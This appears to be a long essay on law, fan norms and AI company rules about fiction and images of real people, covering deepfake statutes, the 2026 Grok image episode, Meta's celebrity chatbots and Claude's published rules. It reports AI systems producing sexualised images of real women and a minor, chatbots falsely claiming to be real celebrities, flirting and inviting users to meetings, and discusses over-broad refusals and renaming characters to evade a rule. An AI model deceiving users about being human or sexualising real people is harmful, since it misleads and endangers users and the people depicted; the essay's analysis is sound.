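Defamation law handles labelled fake images badly. In 1992 the News of the World, a British Sunday newspaper, printed pictures showing the faces of two actors from the soap opera Neighbours on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The actors sued, and in Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995) the House of Lords ruled against them because a reader of the whole article would know that the pictures were fake. Defamation law deals with false statements, so it did not address the actors' objection to the pictures themselves.

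Newer laws deal with images directly. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. It covers digital forgeries, which it defines as intimate images that are made or altered with software and that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". For an image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The act criminalises publishing a forgery or threatening to publish it, but not making one and keeping it private.

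The Act also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for this. Since that date the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has been able to act against those that don't comply.

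England and Wales go further, because they also punish making the image. Since January 2024 it has been an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including a computer-made image that appears to be a photograph or film. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to intentionally create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the maker wanted to cause distress or planned to share the image.

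The European Union's main criminal rule is in its 2024 directive on violence against women, which member states must put into national law by June 2027. It requires them to punish anyone who makes or alters material to show a person apparently engaged in sexually explicit activity and then makes it public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, with lighter duties for obviously creative or satirical work. Disclosure doesn't make a sexual deepfake lawful under the directive. In 2026, EU lawmakers also moved to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

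In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to copyright law that would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The proposal also covered nonsexual imitations, such as a fake video of two singers holding hands, but made exceptions for satire and parody.

South Korea has one of the strictest laws. Since 2020 it has punished people who edit or synthesise recordings of someone's face, body or voice into sexual material against that person's will. After a wave of deepfakes targeting schoolgirls and students, the legislature amended the law in 2024. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute the material, the maximum sentence for making it is seven years, and people who knowingly possess or watch it can go to prison for up to three.

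These rules treat text, drawings and labelled fakes as follows. The entries for labels are partly interpretation, since the American, English and South Korean provisions don't mention labels.

| Rule | Written stories | Drawings | Labelled fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Only if they look like real images | Probably, if the picture itself still looks real |
| England and Wales offences | No | Only if they look like photographs or film | Yes, if the picture still looks like a photograph |
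| EU directive | No | Probably not, if they are obviously drawn | Open to argument |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | No | Only realistic imitations | Yes, apart from satire and parody |
| South Korean law | No | Probably not, unless made by altering a recording | Yes |

If a picture has a large caption across it, an American defendant might be able to argue that nobody would mistake it for a real one. That argument is weaker under the South Korean provision, which depends on what the maker did to the recording rather than whether anyone could be fooled. This is closer to de Ruiter's view that the wrong is using a person's face.

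The same countries have separate, stricter rules about children. In England and Wales, for example, possessing certain sexual drawings of children can be an offence, even if nobody could mistake them for photographs.

None of these image laws covers written stories, but other laws may apply when someone sends a story to its subject. South Korea punishes people who, for sexual gratification, send sexual writing that would cause the recipient shame or disgust. In Britain, repeated unwanted messages can amount to harassment, whatever they contain.

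### Grok in January 2026

Such images can spread quickly through a large social network, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. It produced pictures of women in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing, sometimes in sexual poses. Some of the pictures were of children.

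The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from some 4.6 million images. The New York Times more cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both figures include many images that would not count as intimate images in law. The campaign group also couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented or were real, so its total isn't a count of victims.

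Grok posted many of the images as public replies, often beneath the photograph a woman had shared herself. She could receive a notification that led straight to the altered picture, and friends, relatives and colleagues who looked at her post could see it too.

On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through these replies to paying subscribers. The British government called this an insult to victims because it turned the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and would block such images where they were illegal. Weeks later, journalists reported that Grok could still produce some of these images.

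Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok temporarily. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings over whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. In February the British and Irish data protection authorities started their own inquiries. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices the same month, as part of a wider investigation that had begun before the episode.

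The American TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have covered many of these pictures, because it defines an intimate image as one that shows sexual conduct or certain uncovered parts of the body. A woman whom Grok had put in an ordinary bikini would usually have no right to removal under it. English law includes some images of people in underwear, but swimwear is harder to classify, though the distinction probably mattered little to most of the women whose holiday photographs strangers had altered.

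### What a specification can take from the law

A company writing a behaviour specification can borrow the English statute's phrase about images that appear to be photographs. It gives a model a workable test, under which a caption doesn't excuse a realistic image. The English and South Korean laws punish making an image as well as sharing it, which matters to a company whose product makes images. An image model often has no information about where its user lives or where the image will end up, so it makes sense to apply the stricter rule everywhere.

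The law is much less helpful with stories. The First Amendment restrains American governments, not private companies, so a company may refuse to write a story that the state couldn't ban, and it can't claim that the amendment obliges it to write one. The reasons the defendants in these cases avoided conviction are poor guidance too. Prosecutors had left Baker's story out of the final charges, and Walker's didn't appear in searches by people who weren't looking for that kind of material. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to treat those outcomes as permission to write a torture scene about a user's classmate.

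The law therefore sets only a minimum standard. It rules out some requests, such as a realistic nude image of a classmate, and makes others legally risky, such as a believable false accusation presented as news. But a romance between Markiplier and Jacksepticeye, clearly labelled as fiction and posted where neither is likely to see it, is almost certainly legal in both countries, even though both men have asked fans to stop.

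## What changes when a machine writes the story

The law leaves most RPF alone, so whether a fan writes a particular story depends mainly on her own scruples and on what other fans think. Fiesler and Bruckman (2020) similarly argue in *Copyright, Creativity, and Close-Knit Communities* that social norms take over when copyright law is unclear. Fans developed their norms while writing for one another, but when someone asks an AI assistant for a story, a company's model writes it, and the person who asked may be the only reader.

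### What the norms depended on

Fan writers have reputations to lose. *Social Norm Vulnerability and its Consequences for Privacy and Safety* (Dym and Fiesler, 2020) explains that fans mostly use pseudonyms attached to lasting profiles, so a writer can hide her legal name and still be known for her work. Someone who asks an assistant for a story has no such reputation at stake. The company behind the assistant does, but its reputation suffers mainly from stories that make the news, so it has more reason to worry about stories about Taylor Swift than stories about a user's classmate.

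Fans also enforce norms by objecting. Fiesler's *Everything I Needed to Know* gives examples of communities that shamed or ostracised writers for plagiarism or for selling their fan fiction. This never worked perfectly. Dym and Fiesler interviewed 25 fans in 2018 and concluded that norms break down when groups of fans disagree, when outsiders such as journalists intervene, and above all when a platform's design works against them.

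In a private chat there are no peers to object. A model can refuse, but its refusal is a poor substitute for a friend saying she would leave the singer's wife out of the story. The friend can explain the custom and may change her mind, and if enough fans change theirs, the custom changes too. A user who disagrees with a refusal can only reword the request or try another product. But nobody in a private chat will harass the user the way some Minecraft fans harassed people over streamers' boundaries.

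AO3's tags depend on a shared vocabulary, which volunteers maintain by linking tags that mean the same thing. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) found the tags informative enough to base a measure of story similarity on them. A prompt can contain much the same information as tags, such as the pairing and the mood, but it instructs the model and doesn't warn later readers. The warning is the easiest condition to restore, because an assistant can put tags at the top of the story.

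Writing used to be slow, which limited how many stories one person could produce about a singer and gave the writer time to reconsider. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) quotes an April 2025 Reddit post by a fan author who had published every two weeks for years. She complained that a devoted reader had been pasting each of her chapters into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one, and wrote that "it hurt my chest." A reader too impatient to wait two weeks for a chapter is unlikely to take the time to consider whether a story is fair to its subject.

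Fan fiction is also mostly unpaid. FanLib, a company that tried to build a YouTube for fan fiction, failed partly because fans objected to outsiders making money from their work, even with the copyright holders' approval. A company that sells access to a model breaks this norm whatever the user intends. That should also matter to the person being written about, because a business now earns money from stories that use her name.

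Readers' knowledge of the genre is the condition that survives best. A person who asks for a romance about two singers knows that it is invented. If she posts it elsewhere, other readers may not know that, and her own awareness is less certain when she talks to a chatbot that somebody else has made.

### What people ask for

AI companies publish little about how people use their models for fiction. Gupta and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. The institute offered people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 if they agreed to let it publish their chats.

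The first release contained 573,453 conversations in English. After filtering out obvious non-fiction, such as programming questions, the researchers had another OpenAI model read the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and decide whether the user wanted fiction. They also labelled 300 conversations themselves, and agreed with 97% of the model's fiction labels.

Users asked for fiction in about 34% of all the conversations. Of these conversations, 49% were requests for fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit, with some overlap. The explicit category includes requests that the chatbot refused, so it is a better measure of what users asked for than of what the chatbot wrote.

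Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one of them started nearly the same scene, about a pregnant video game character going into labour, thousands of times. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. The free service also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a typical user wants, though they show how much fiction one determined person can now request.

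They don't show how much of it was RPF. The researchers defined fan fiction as stories that borrow from "existing intellectual properties", such as television shows, games and books. A romance about two real singers doesn't borrow from any of these, so it could count as fiction but not as fan fiction.

One user mentioned the actor Matthew Broderick in more than 200 conversations. In one, a character called Paige learns that he is her father, which is ordinary RPF. In another, the user asked for a fictional article about Broderick, "who played Holden Caulfield" in a nonexistent film of *The Catcher in the Rye*. The user may have meant both as play, but the article would be much more likely than the story to mislead someone who found it elsewhere.

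Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, count real people. Character.AI is a site where users create chatbots for others to talk to. Between July 2024 and January 2025, they collected public chatbots. They started with creators featured on the homepage, then moved on to the accounts those creators followed, taking up to five chatbots from each. They analysed 2.1 million English greetings, the messages that open a conversation. Software identified the names in the greetings, language models matched the names to fandoms, and one of the researchers reviewed the results.

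By the stricter measure, about a quarter of the chatbots belonged to a fandom. Members of K-pop groups accounted for 6.6% of the chats with fandom characters, other celebrities for 2.4% and athletes for 1.1%. Many of the other celebrities were YouTube influencers, whom JanitorAI's rules exclude. Altogether, users had started 2.2 billion chats with imitations of real people.

That figure counts chats, not people, and a few very popular chatbots attract most of the site's activity. The sample probably favours popular creators, and it leaves out private chatbots. It covers only greetings, so it can't show how many chats became sexual.

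The greetings do show what role users are meant to play. Two students who didn't know the purpose of the research each rated 300 of them. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 43% of their answers and more powerful in 17%. Romance was common, often with a jealous or distant boyfriend. These figures cover invented characters as well as real people, but the format is the same for both. In most slash, the reader watches two singers fall in love, but a chatbot can cast her as a singer's girlfriend.

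### When the star answers back

Suppose someone writes a story in which Ines Marlow, the hypothetical singer, lies awake in a hotel room. Readers can tell from the narration that somebody is imagining her. A chatbot playing Marlow has no narrator. It speaks as "I", addresses the user directly and responds to whatever the user says, in a conversation that need not end.

Having a chatbot play a real person, such as Marlow, causes a problem if the user asks whether it is really her. Lee and Joseph write that researchers who evaluate role-play models value those that stay in character. That is harmless when a chatbot plays an invented detective, but a chatbot playing Marlow would have to tell the user that he is talking to Marlow herself, a living woman who has never heard of him.

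Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* describes several weeks of testing Meta's celebrity chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in 2025. The chatbots frequently insisted that they were the real stars, made sexual advances and proposed meetings. After the tester said he was single, a Swift chatbot asked, "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?" Swift chatbots also invited him to her home in Nashville and onto her tour bus.

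Users made many of these chatbots with a Meta tool, but a product leader in the company's generative AI division made at least three, including two of Swift. She also made one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Meta said her chatbots were for product testing, but users had interacted with them more than 10 million times in total.

When Reuters asked the chatbots of adult stars for intimate pictures, they produced photorealistic images of the stars in lingerie or in the bath. A chatbot of Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company's tools should not have made any of these images and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of its rules.

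Stone defended the characters themselves, saying that Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters that it had labelled as parodies. Reuters found that some had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before Reuters published its article.

The parody label is unconvincing even where Meta used it. Parody makes fun of something, and flirting with a stranger in Swift's name doesn't obviously make fun of her. A label on a profile page does little good if the chatbot then contradicts it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the chatbots would qualify for the exception for entirely new work under California's right of publicity, because they simply used the stars' images.

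The OECD entry *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025) classifies the case as an incident, meaning harm had already occurred, because using someone's likeness without permission violates their rights. It relies on news coverage, so it adds a judgement but no new evidence.

SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland was more worried about stalkers. Tinhats had to find hints of a secret romance in song lyrics and interviews, but a chatbot can tell a fan outright that the star wants to meet him. The risk is plausible, though Crabtree-Ireland didn't cite a case in which this had led to stalking.

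The user can be in danger too. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems died after a fall on his way to New York, where a Meta chatbot had invited him to visit it. Meta had developed an earlier version of that persona with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, but a celebrity's consent to a chatbot of herself does not make it safe for the chatbot to claim to be human or to arrange a meeting.

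Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked at length with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The ban protects teenagers, but adults can still talk to a chatbot that imitates a singer who never agreed to it.

### Is the company an author?

A company's responsibility for a story depends partly on how much of it the company's model wrote. In one WildChat conversation, a user supplied a 182-word plot about time travel, ending with "Add some dialogues". The model returned 679 words, including all the dialogue. If the story had been a sex scene between two actors, the model would have chosen much of what they said and did. The company also sells the service and decides which requests its model refuses, so it has far more influence over the result than a pen manufacturer does.

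People who see the model as a writing tool can point to how much the user does. Gupta and colleagues found that many users write long, specific prompts and revise them repeatedly, and suggest these users are arguably co-authors. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that a prompt contains too few choices to produce art. Gupta and colleagues reply that readers of fan fiction may care mainly about the large choices, such as who the characters are and how they feel about each other. In RPF, the user makes the most important of these choices, which is which real person to write about. The user also decides whether to publish the story. If companies were to blame for everything users did with their models' writing, they would probably refuse harmless romances and political satire too.

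Both sides are partly right, because the company and the user control different things. A ghostwriter who agrees to write a cruel story about her client's neighbour shares the blame for it, even though it was the client's idea. She is much less to blame if the client asks for an affectionate story about a film star and then, without warning her, sends it to the star's children. Similarly, a company is responsible for what its model writes at a user's request, while the user is mainly responsible for publishing or delivering it. The user's share of responsibility grows if she lies to the model about who the subject is.

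The company bears more responsibility when a chatbot is public. One user writes the greeting, the model writes the replies, and a second user reads them. The chatbot's creator never sees those replies, so they can't correct them. Lee and Joseph note that companies can't easily control a conversation after the greeting either. But the company can monitor conversations and take the chatbot down, and if it can't control what an imitation of a living singer says, it has good reason not to host one. Meta had even less of an excuse for the chatbots its own employee made, since it supplied the persona, the model and the audience.

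### What fans think of AI writing

*Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) surveyed fan fiction readers and writers between May and July 2024. The researchers discarded 332 of the 489 responses as the work of bots, which left 157 people, 90 of them writers.

Of these respondents, 92% agreed that fan fiction is a space for human creativity, and 43% opposed bringing more AI into it. Another 26% were cautious but open-minded, 24% said it depended on how people used AI, and only two people were excited. Most objected much less to limited uses, and 83% would read a story whose author had used AI just for spelling and grammar. Nine of the 90 writers thought it was acceptable for AI to write the whole story. Writers with more than ten years in fandom were more resistant than newcomers.

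The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, social media and private chat servers, and nearly half had been in fandom for over a decade. The results may therefore overstate opposition among AO3's millions of users. Opinions may also have changed since 2024. The figures concern fan fiction in general, so they don't show whether fans would object more or less strongly to a machine-written story about a real singer.

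One reason for the opposition is that fans value contact with one another. Three quarters of survey respondents saw reading fan fiction as a social activity. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) reports that AO3 authors have received generic, apparently automated comments since April 2024, and that some now doubt whether their praise comes from a person. Fans have also begun to accuse writers of using AI. The Daily Dot quotes someone who warned that a false accusation belittles the writer's hard work. Two thirds of survey respondents weren't sure they could identify an AI-written story, so these accusations are probably often wrong.

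Many fans also object to how companies obtain training data. Some were dismayed to learn that Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages used to train models, contained their stories. AO3 blocked its crawler in December 2022, and the archive's lawyers told the US Copyright Office that fan authors should be able to opt out of training. For their own dataset, Johnson and colleagues asked each author for permission and promised not to train models on the stories. In *Generative AI and the Next Stage of Fan Art*, Lamerichs (2023) found similar complaints among people who make or follow fan art, along with criticism of those who sell AI images.

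These complaints are about the people whose work went into the model. They are separate from objections by the people it writes about, so a company can't answer one by dealing with the other. Hudson Williams would have just as much reason to object to a romance about himself and Connor Storrie if the company paid every fan author whose stories it used. Even if both actors agreed to the romance, the fan authors could still complain that the company had taken their work.

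Many fans who write RPF want companies to ask before using their stories, but have never asked the singers they write about. They can reply that a company copies whole works and makes money from them, while a fan invents a story and gives it away. That difference is real, but it won't satisfy a singer who dislikes how a fan has portrayed her. The opt-out that AO3's lawyers requested for authors is close to the rule many fans already accept for celebrities, under which writers may go ahead until the subject objects. A fan who thinks an opt-out is too weak to protect her own stories has some reason to wonder whether it is enough for the singer.

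## What current assistant and image-model rules say about real people

Many people already ask AI models for fiction about real people, so companies have to write rules without waiting for fans and singers to agree on any. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, is a useful example because it publishes two sets of rules that affect these requests. Its system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation begins, covers what Claude should write and avoid. Its usage policy covers what people may do with Claude. The two often lead to different answers to the same request.

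### One sentence about public figures

According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page with the English text of the prompt dated 1 September 2026, Claude is happy to write creative content about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". It also avoids persuasive content that "attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". Anthropic doesn't define a public figure or make exceptions for satire, the dead or people who enjoy being written about.

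The rule predates September. Anthropic's *System Prompts* has nearly the same wording for an earlier model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April 2026. The sentence was still in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) on 9 November. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by then, so the Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't show what the company tells its newest model. But because the sentence remained in the two Opus prompts, Anthropic probably hadn't dropped the rule.

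Anthropic's rule on "content involving real, named public figures" is presumably about fiction. It can't be meant literally, because it would then include obituaries, and the same prompt lets Claude discuss virtually any topic factually. The separate rule on invented quotations in persuasive writing, which covers speeches, adverts and opinion articles, also suggests a narrower meaning, since it would be unnecessary if Claude avoided all writing about public figures.

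"Avoids" is also weaker than Anthropic's wording on children, under which Claude "NEVER creates romantic or sexual content" involving minors. The word seems to allow exceptions, but Anthropic doesn't give any. The November prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 add to the uncertainty by telling Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", a bar that merely playful or uncomfortable requests don't meet. A silly love story about two adult pop stars would rarely meet it. Claude could treat the public-figures rule as an exception to this general instruction, or it could write the story because nobody would be seriously harmed. The published Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't contain the instruction, so different Claude models might give different answers.

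These prompts apply to Claude's website, desktop app and mobile apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on the same models. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. In those chats, Claude could look up whether an actor has objected to RPF about him, but people outside Anthropic can't read what the company tells it to do.

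Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks changes to the prompts, found signs of further unpublished instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) explains that he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that had disappeared from the published text. The model's reply described extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only part of them.

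### What the usage policy covers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies much more widely. The version online on 26 November 2026 covers people who use the apps, developers who use the API, and the customers of whatever those developers build. Its universal standards contain no general rule about fiction on real people, but they ban several things that such fiction might involve:

- sexually explicit content of any kind, including descriptions of sex acts and erotic chats
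- content that sexualises minors, including in fiction and role-play
- intimate images made without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones
- shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing individuals
- impersonating people in order to mislead others about who said or wrote something
- misusing private information, such as health data or contact details that aren't public

Anthropic's impersonation rule "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which is very close to the fan norm that a writer should label a story as invented. However, the exception applies only to impersonation. The ban on humiliating individuals has no exception for satire, although a satirist may well want to humiliate a politician. Anthropic probably doesn't intend to forbid jokes about presidents, but a developer building a satire app would have to rely on that guess.

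Anthropic's wording is stricter for politics. Users may not make content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, and the policy specifically mentions fabricated statements and synthetic media that isn't disclosed as synthetic. A satirical speech under a heading that clearly marks it as satire wouldn't break this rule, but the same speech on a copy of the candidate's letterhead would.

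The policy also covers what users do with Claude's writing. Users may not spread misleading information about a person, so someone who removes the label from a story and posts it as gossip breaks the policy even if the original story was acceptable. Anthropic can warn such users or suspend their accounts, though it will seldom know what they post elsewhere. It also notes that its automatic safeguards sometimes block a response, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

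Oddly, the two texts can treat the same story, about the same singers and from the same model, differently. If a developer used the API to build an app for chaste romances between adult singers, the universal standards would give Anthropic little reason to object as long as the stories were clearly labeled and humiliated nobody. Someone who asked for the same romance in Claude's own app would run into the public-figures rule.

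### Eight requests

The table below applies the wording of both texts to eight requests. Everyone depicted is an adult, and every item except the fake interview is clearly labeled as fiction. "Not covered" means the text has no rule on the point.

| Request | Claude apps (Fable 5.1 prompt) | All users (universal standards of the usage policy) |
|---|---|---|
| A satirical sketch about a senator's voting record | Avoid | Allowed as disclosed satire, unless it counts as humiliation |
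| A romance between two singers | Avoid | Not covered |
| An explicit version of that romance | Avoid | Banned |
| An explicit story about a classmate | Not covered | Banned |
| A romance about an actor who has asked fans to stop | Avoid, because he is famous | Not covered |
| A fake leaked interview with a singer | Avoid | Banned |
| A cartoon of two actors kissing | Unclear | Not covered |
| A photorealistic image of the same kiss | Unclear | Banned if someone uses it to mislead people, otherwise not covered |

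These entries are interpretations of written rules, not results from testing Claude. Training also shapes what Claude writes, so Claude won't necessarily do everything the prompt leaves unaddressed. The prompt does have some effect. It includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison tried the same request, he got nearly the same answer. But a request copied from the prompt is the easiest test, and the result doesn't show how Claude would handle a request about a senator.

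The company's rules and fan norms match most closely on the request for a fake leaked interview. This request also shows why the exception for disclosed fiction is useful. The policy would probably allow the transcript if the user labeled it "a short story" and made up the magazine.

### Who gets the most protection

Taken alone, the public-figures rule restricts stories about the people fans most readily accept as subjects. If someone asks for a gentle romance between two members of a boy band in the Claude app, then under the prompt, Claude should avoid writing it. The rule doesn't apply if she asks for the same plot about two colleagues in her accounts department, using their real names.

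Other rules close part of this gap, and the strongest of them protect children. Anthropic forbids any romantic content about minors in the apps, which is stricter than Wattpad's rule, which lets teenage characters kiss. Claude must also refuse romantic content directed at a minor, such as a love story written as a gift for a girl at school. It must not assume that the user is also a minor, or that the request would be acceptable if he were. Claude cannot reliably tell a sixteen-year-old with a crush from an adult, though the teenager might find the rule harsh.

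For adults, the usage policy bans the explicit story about a classmate, but only because it bans all explicit content. The classmate gets no more protection than a film star or a fictional character. That works as long as Anthropic doesn't allow erotica. If the company later allowed explicit fiction for adults, the classmate would lose her main protection unless it also wrote a new rule to cover her.

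The ban on harassment covers a story meant to mock a colleague, and the privacy rule covers one that reveals her real diagnosis. Neither text has a rule that clearly covers an affectionate story about two people in accounts, with no sex and no secrets. The writer may mean no harm, but the two may still dread coming to work after their colleagues have read it. A careful model might ask what the story is for.

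The public-figures rule also works only when Claude recognises the name. The best-known people therefore get the most reliable protection, although they have publicists and are the people strangers are least likely to confuse with their fictional versions.

Neither text has a rule for people who have objected to fiction about themselves. In the app, Hudson Williams, who has objected to RPF, gets the same protection as an actor who loves fan fiction, because both are famous. Under the usage policy, his objection makes no difference to a labelled, non-explicit romance. Alex Horne, who has sought out stories about himself for years, couldn't rely on the app to write one for him.

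The rule also leaves a gap by covering only "named" public figures. A user could get around it by renaming the characters, as the Led Zeppelin writers did. Anthropic closed this gap in its rules on drawing cartoon characters, which require Claude to judge a request "by what the finished picture would add up to", so describing a fast blue hedgehog counts as asking for Sonic. Anthropic may have left the gap open for real people on purpose, since novelists have long based characters on politicians and given them new names.

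### Drawings and photorealistic images

The Fable 5.1 prompt has several hundred words of rules, with worked examples, for pictures that Claude draws with code. They forbid known characters, logos, album covers and copies of particular artworks, but don't mention real people's faces. The public-figures rule mentions only "writing content", and it's unclear whether that includes a cartoon of two actors drawn by writing code. If the actors were wearing costumes from a recent superhero film, Claude would have to refuse because of the costumes, so the studio's designs have clearer protection than the actors' faces.

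The simplest explanation is that Anthropic hasn't needed a detailed rule on likenesses. Willison notes that, unlike OpenAI and Google, it has no specialist text-to-image model. He supposes that it added the rules on characters because Fable had become good enough at drawing with code for such rules to matter. It is much harder to produce a convincing photograph of two actors with code than to draw a cartoon hedgehog.

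Claude can still help someone make a photorealistic image by writing a prompt for another company's image model. Anthropic bans users from facilitating intimate images made without consent, which would cover a prompt for a nude picture. A kiss between two clothed actors probably isn't an intimate image, though the universal standards don't define the term. The policy therefore treats the cartoon and the photorealistic image almost identically until somebody uses the realistic one to mislead people. The policy doesn't address the objection that the realistic image uses the actors' own faces.

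Companies that do sell image and video tools have used other criteria. OpenAI's opt-in rule for Sora would have required both actors to agree before anyone could make a video of them kissing. The restriction X announced for Grok in January 2026 covered revealing clothing, so it did not apply to a kiss between clothed actors. Meta relied on parody labels to defend its celebrity chatbots in 2025. JanitorAI's rule, which allows celebrities but not influencers, comes closest to the opposite of the Claude app's rule for text.

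OpenAI's rule is the best of these for the photorealistic kiss, because it takes account of what the two actors want. It would suit the senator sketch poorly, because a satirist should not need a senator's agreement.

### Why a company might choose a broad rule

Anthropic gives no reasons for the public-figures rule in its prompts, so any explanation is partly a guess. The risk of defamation suits is an obvious possible reason. A user might ask for a believable story about a singer's affair, remove the label marking it as fiction and post it, and the singer might sue the model's developer. American law makes defamation harder to prove for public figures than for private people, so a company worried only about losing in court would have more reason to restrict stories about private people. But celebrities are more likely to have the money to sue, and even a case the company wins can be expensive.

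Lawsuits seem to influence these prompts. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. Anthropic added it within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence. No similar event explains the public-figures rule, which was already in place in April.

Elections are another likely reason for the rule. A fake endorsement could spread widely in the last days of a campaign, before anyone had time to correct it. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat all parties alike, and in November it told Opus 5 to answer questions about every politician with the same effort and tone. If Claude wrote a cruel sketch about one party's leader and a mild one about another's, people would post the two side by side as proof of bias. Writing neither prevents that comparison. These concerns explain the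 rule well for politicians, but they hardly explain why it also covers singers.

Companies' concern for their reputation better explains the rules about singers, since a chatbot that imitates Taylor Swift is much more likely to make the news than one that imitates someone's colleague.

The rule applies only to conversations in Anthropic-branded apps, which also suggests that the company cares about what its own product appears to endorse. If Anthropic thought that all fiction about celebrities wronged them, it could have put the rule in the usage policy, where it would bind developers too. A more charitable explanation, which may also be true, is that a developer who builds a satire app can design labels and checks to suit it, while a general assistant has to handle whatever people ask.

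Finally, a broad rule is easier to enforce. A model can usually recognise a famous name, but it can't tell whether the subject would mind, whether the user will keep the label or whether two actors have given permission, and checking would take time in every conversation. Ease of enforcement would also explain why the rule leaves out private people, whose names Claude can't recognise, but not why the prompt lacks a rule for users who say outright that a character is their manager.

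### What the rule costs

These rules restrict satire the most. In its prompts, Anthropic asks Claude to write persuasive essays for political positions it disagrees with, presenting the best case their defenders would make. A user can therefore get a serious argument against a senator's vote on hospital funding. But Claude is supposed to avoid writing a sketch in which the senator explains the vote to a waiting room full of patients, although the sketch makes much the same criticism and fewer readers would mistake it for a report.

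The rule also affects writing that few people would call RPF. It would cover a teacher's short play in which Abraham Lincoln meets Charles Darwin, because both were real, named public figures, even though the play can't hurt them or their children now. Curtis Sittenfeld could not have relied on the app for help with a chapter of Rodham, her novel about Hillary Clinton. Even a passing joke might count, since Anthropic doesn't explain how large a part someone must play before a story "involves" them.

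It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a user who gets a refusal may write the sketch herself, rename the senator, switch to another company's assistant or give up, and Anthropic would see little of that. Joanne Jang had the same worry about image rules at OpenAI. Some of these users will move to products with few rules, where they might next ask for the explicit story about the classmate.

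Claude may be more flexible in practice than its prompt suggests. The word "avoids" gives it some discretion, so it might write the Lincoln play and decline a cruel sex comedy about a living actor. But users can't tell in advance which requests Claude will accept, and two people who ask for the same sketch may get different answers. Developers have more certainty because the usage policy contains an exception for disclosed satire and fiction.

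When Claude declines to draw a known character, Anthropic tells it to offer something original instead, and it could do the same with public figures. An axolotl works well in place of a hedgehog on a birthday banner. Similarly, an invented pop star would satisfy some people who want a romance, though not fans who care about two particular singers. But an invented senator would work poorly in a sketch about hospital funding if the real senator voted against it, because the sketch would lose its connection to that vote.
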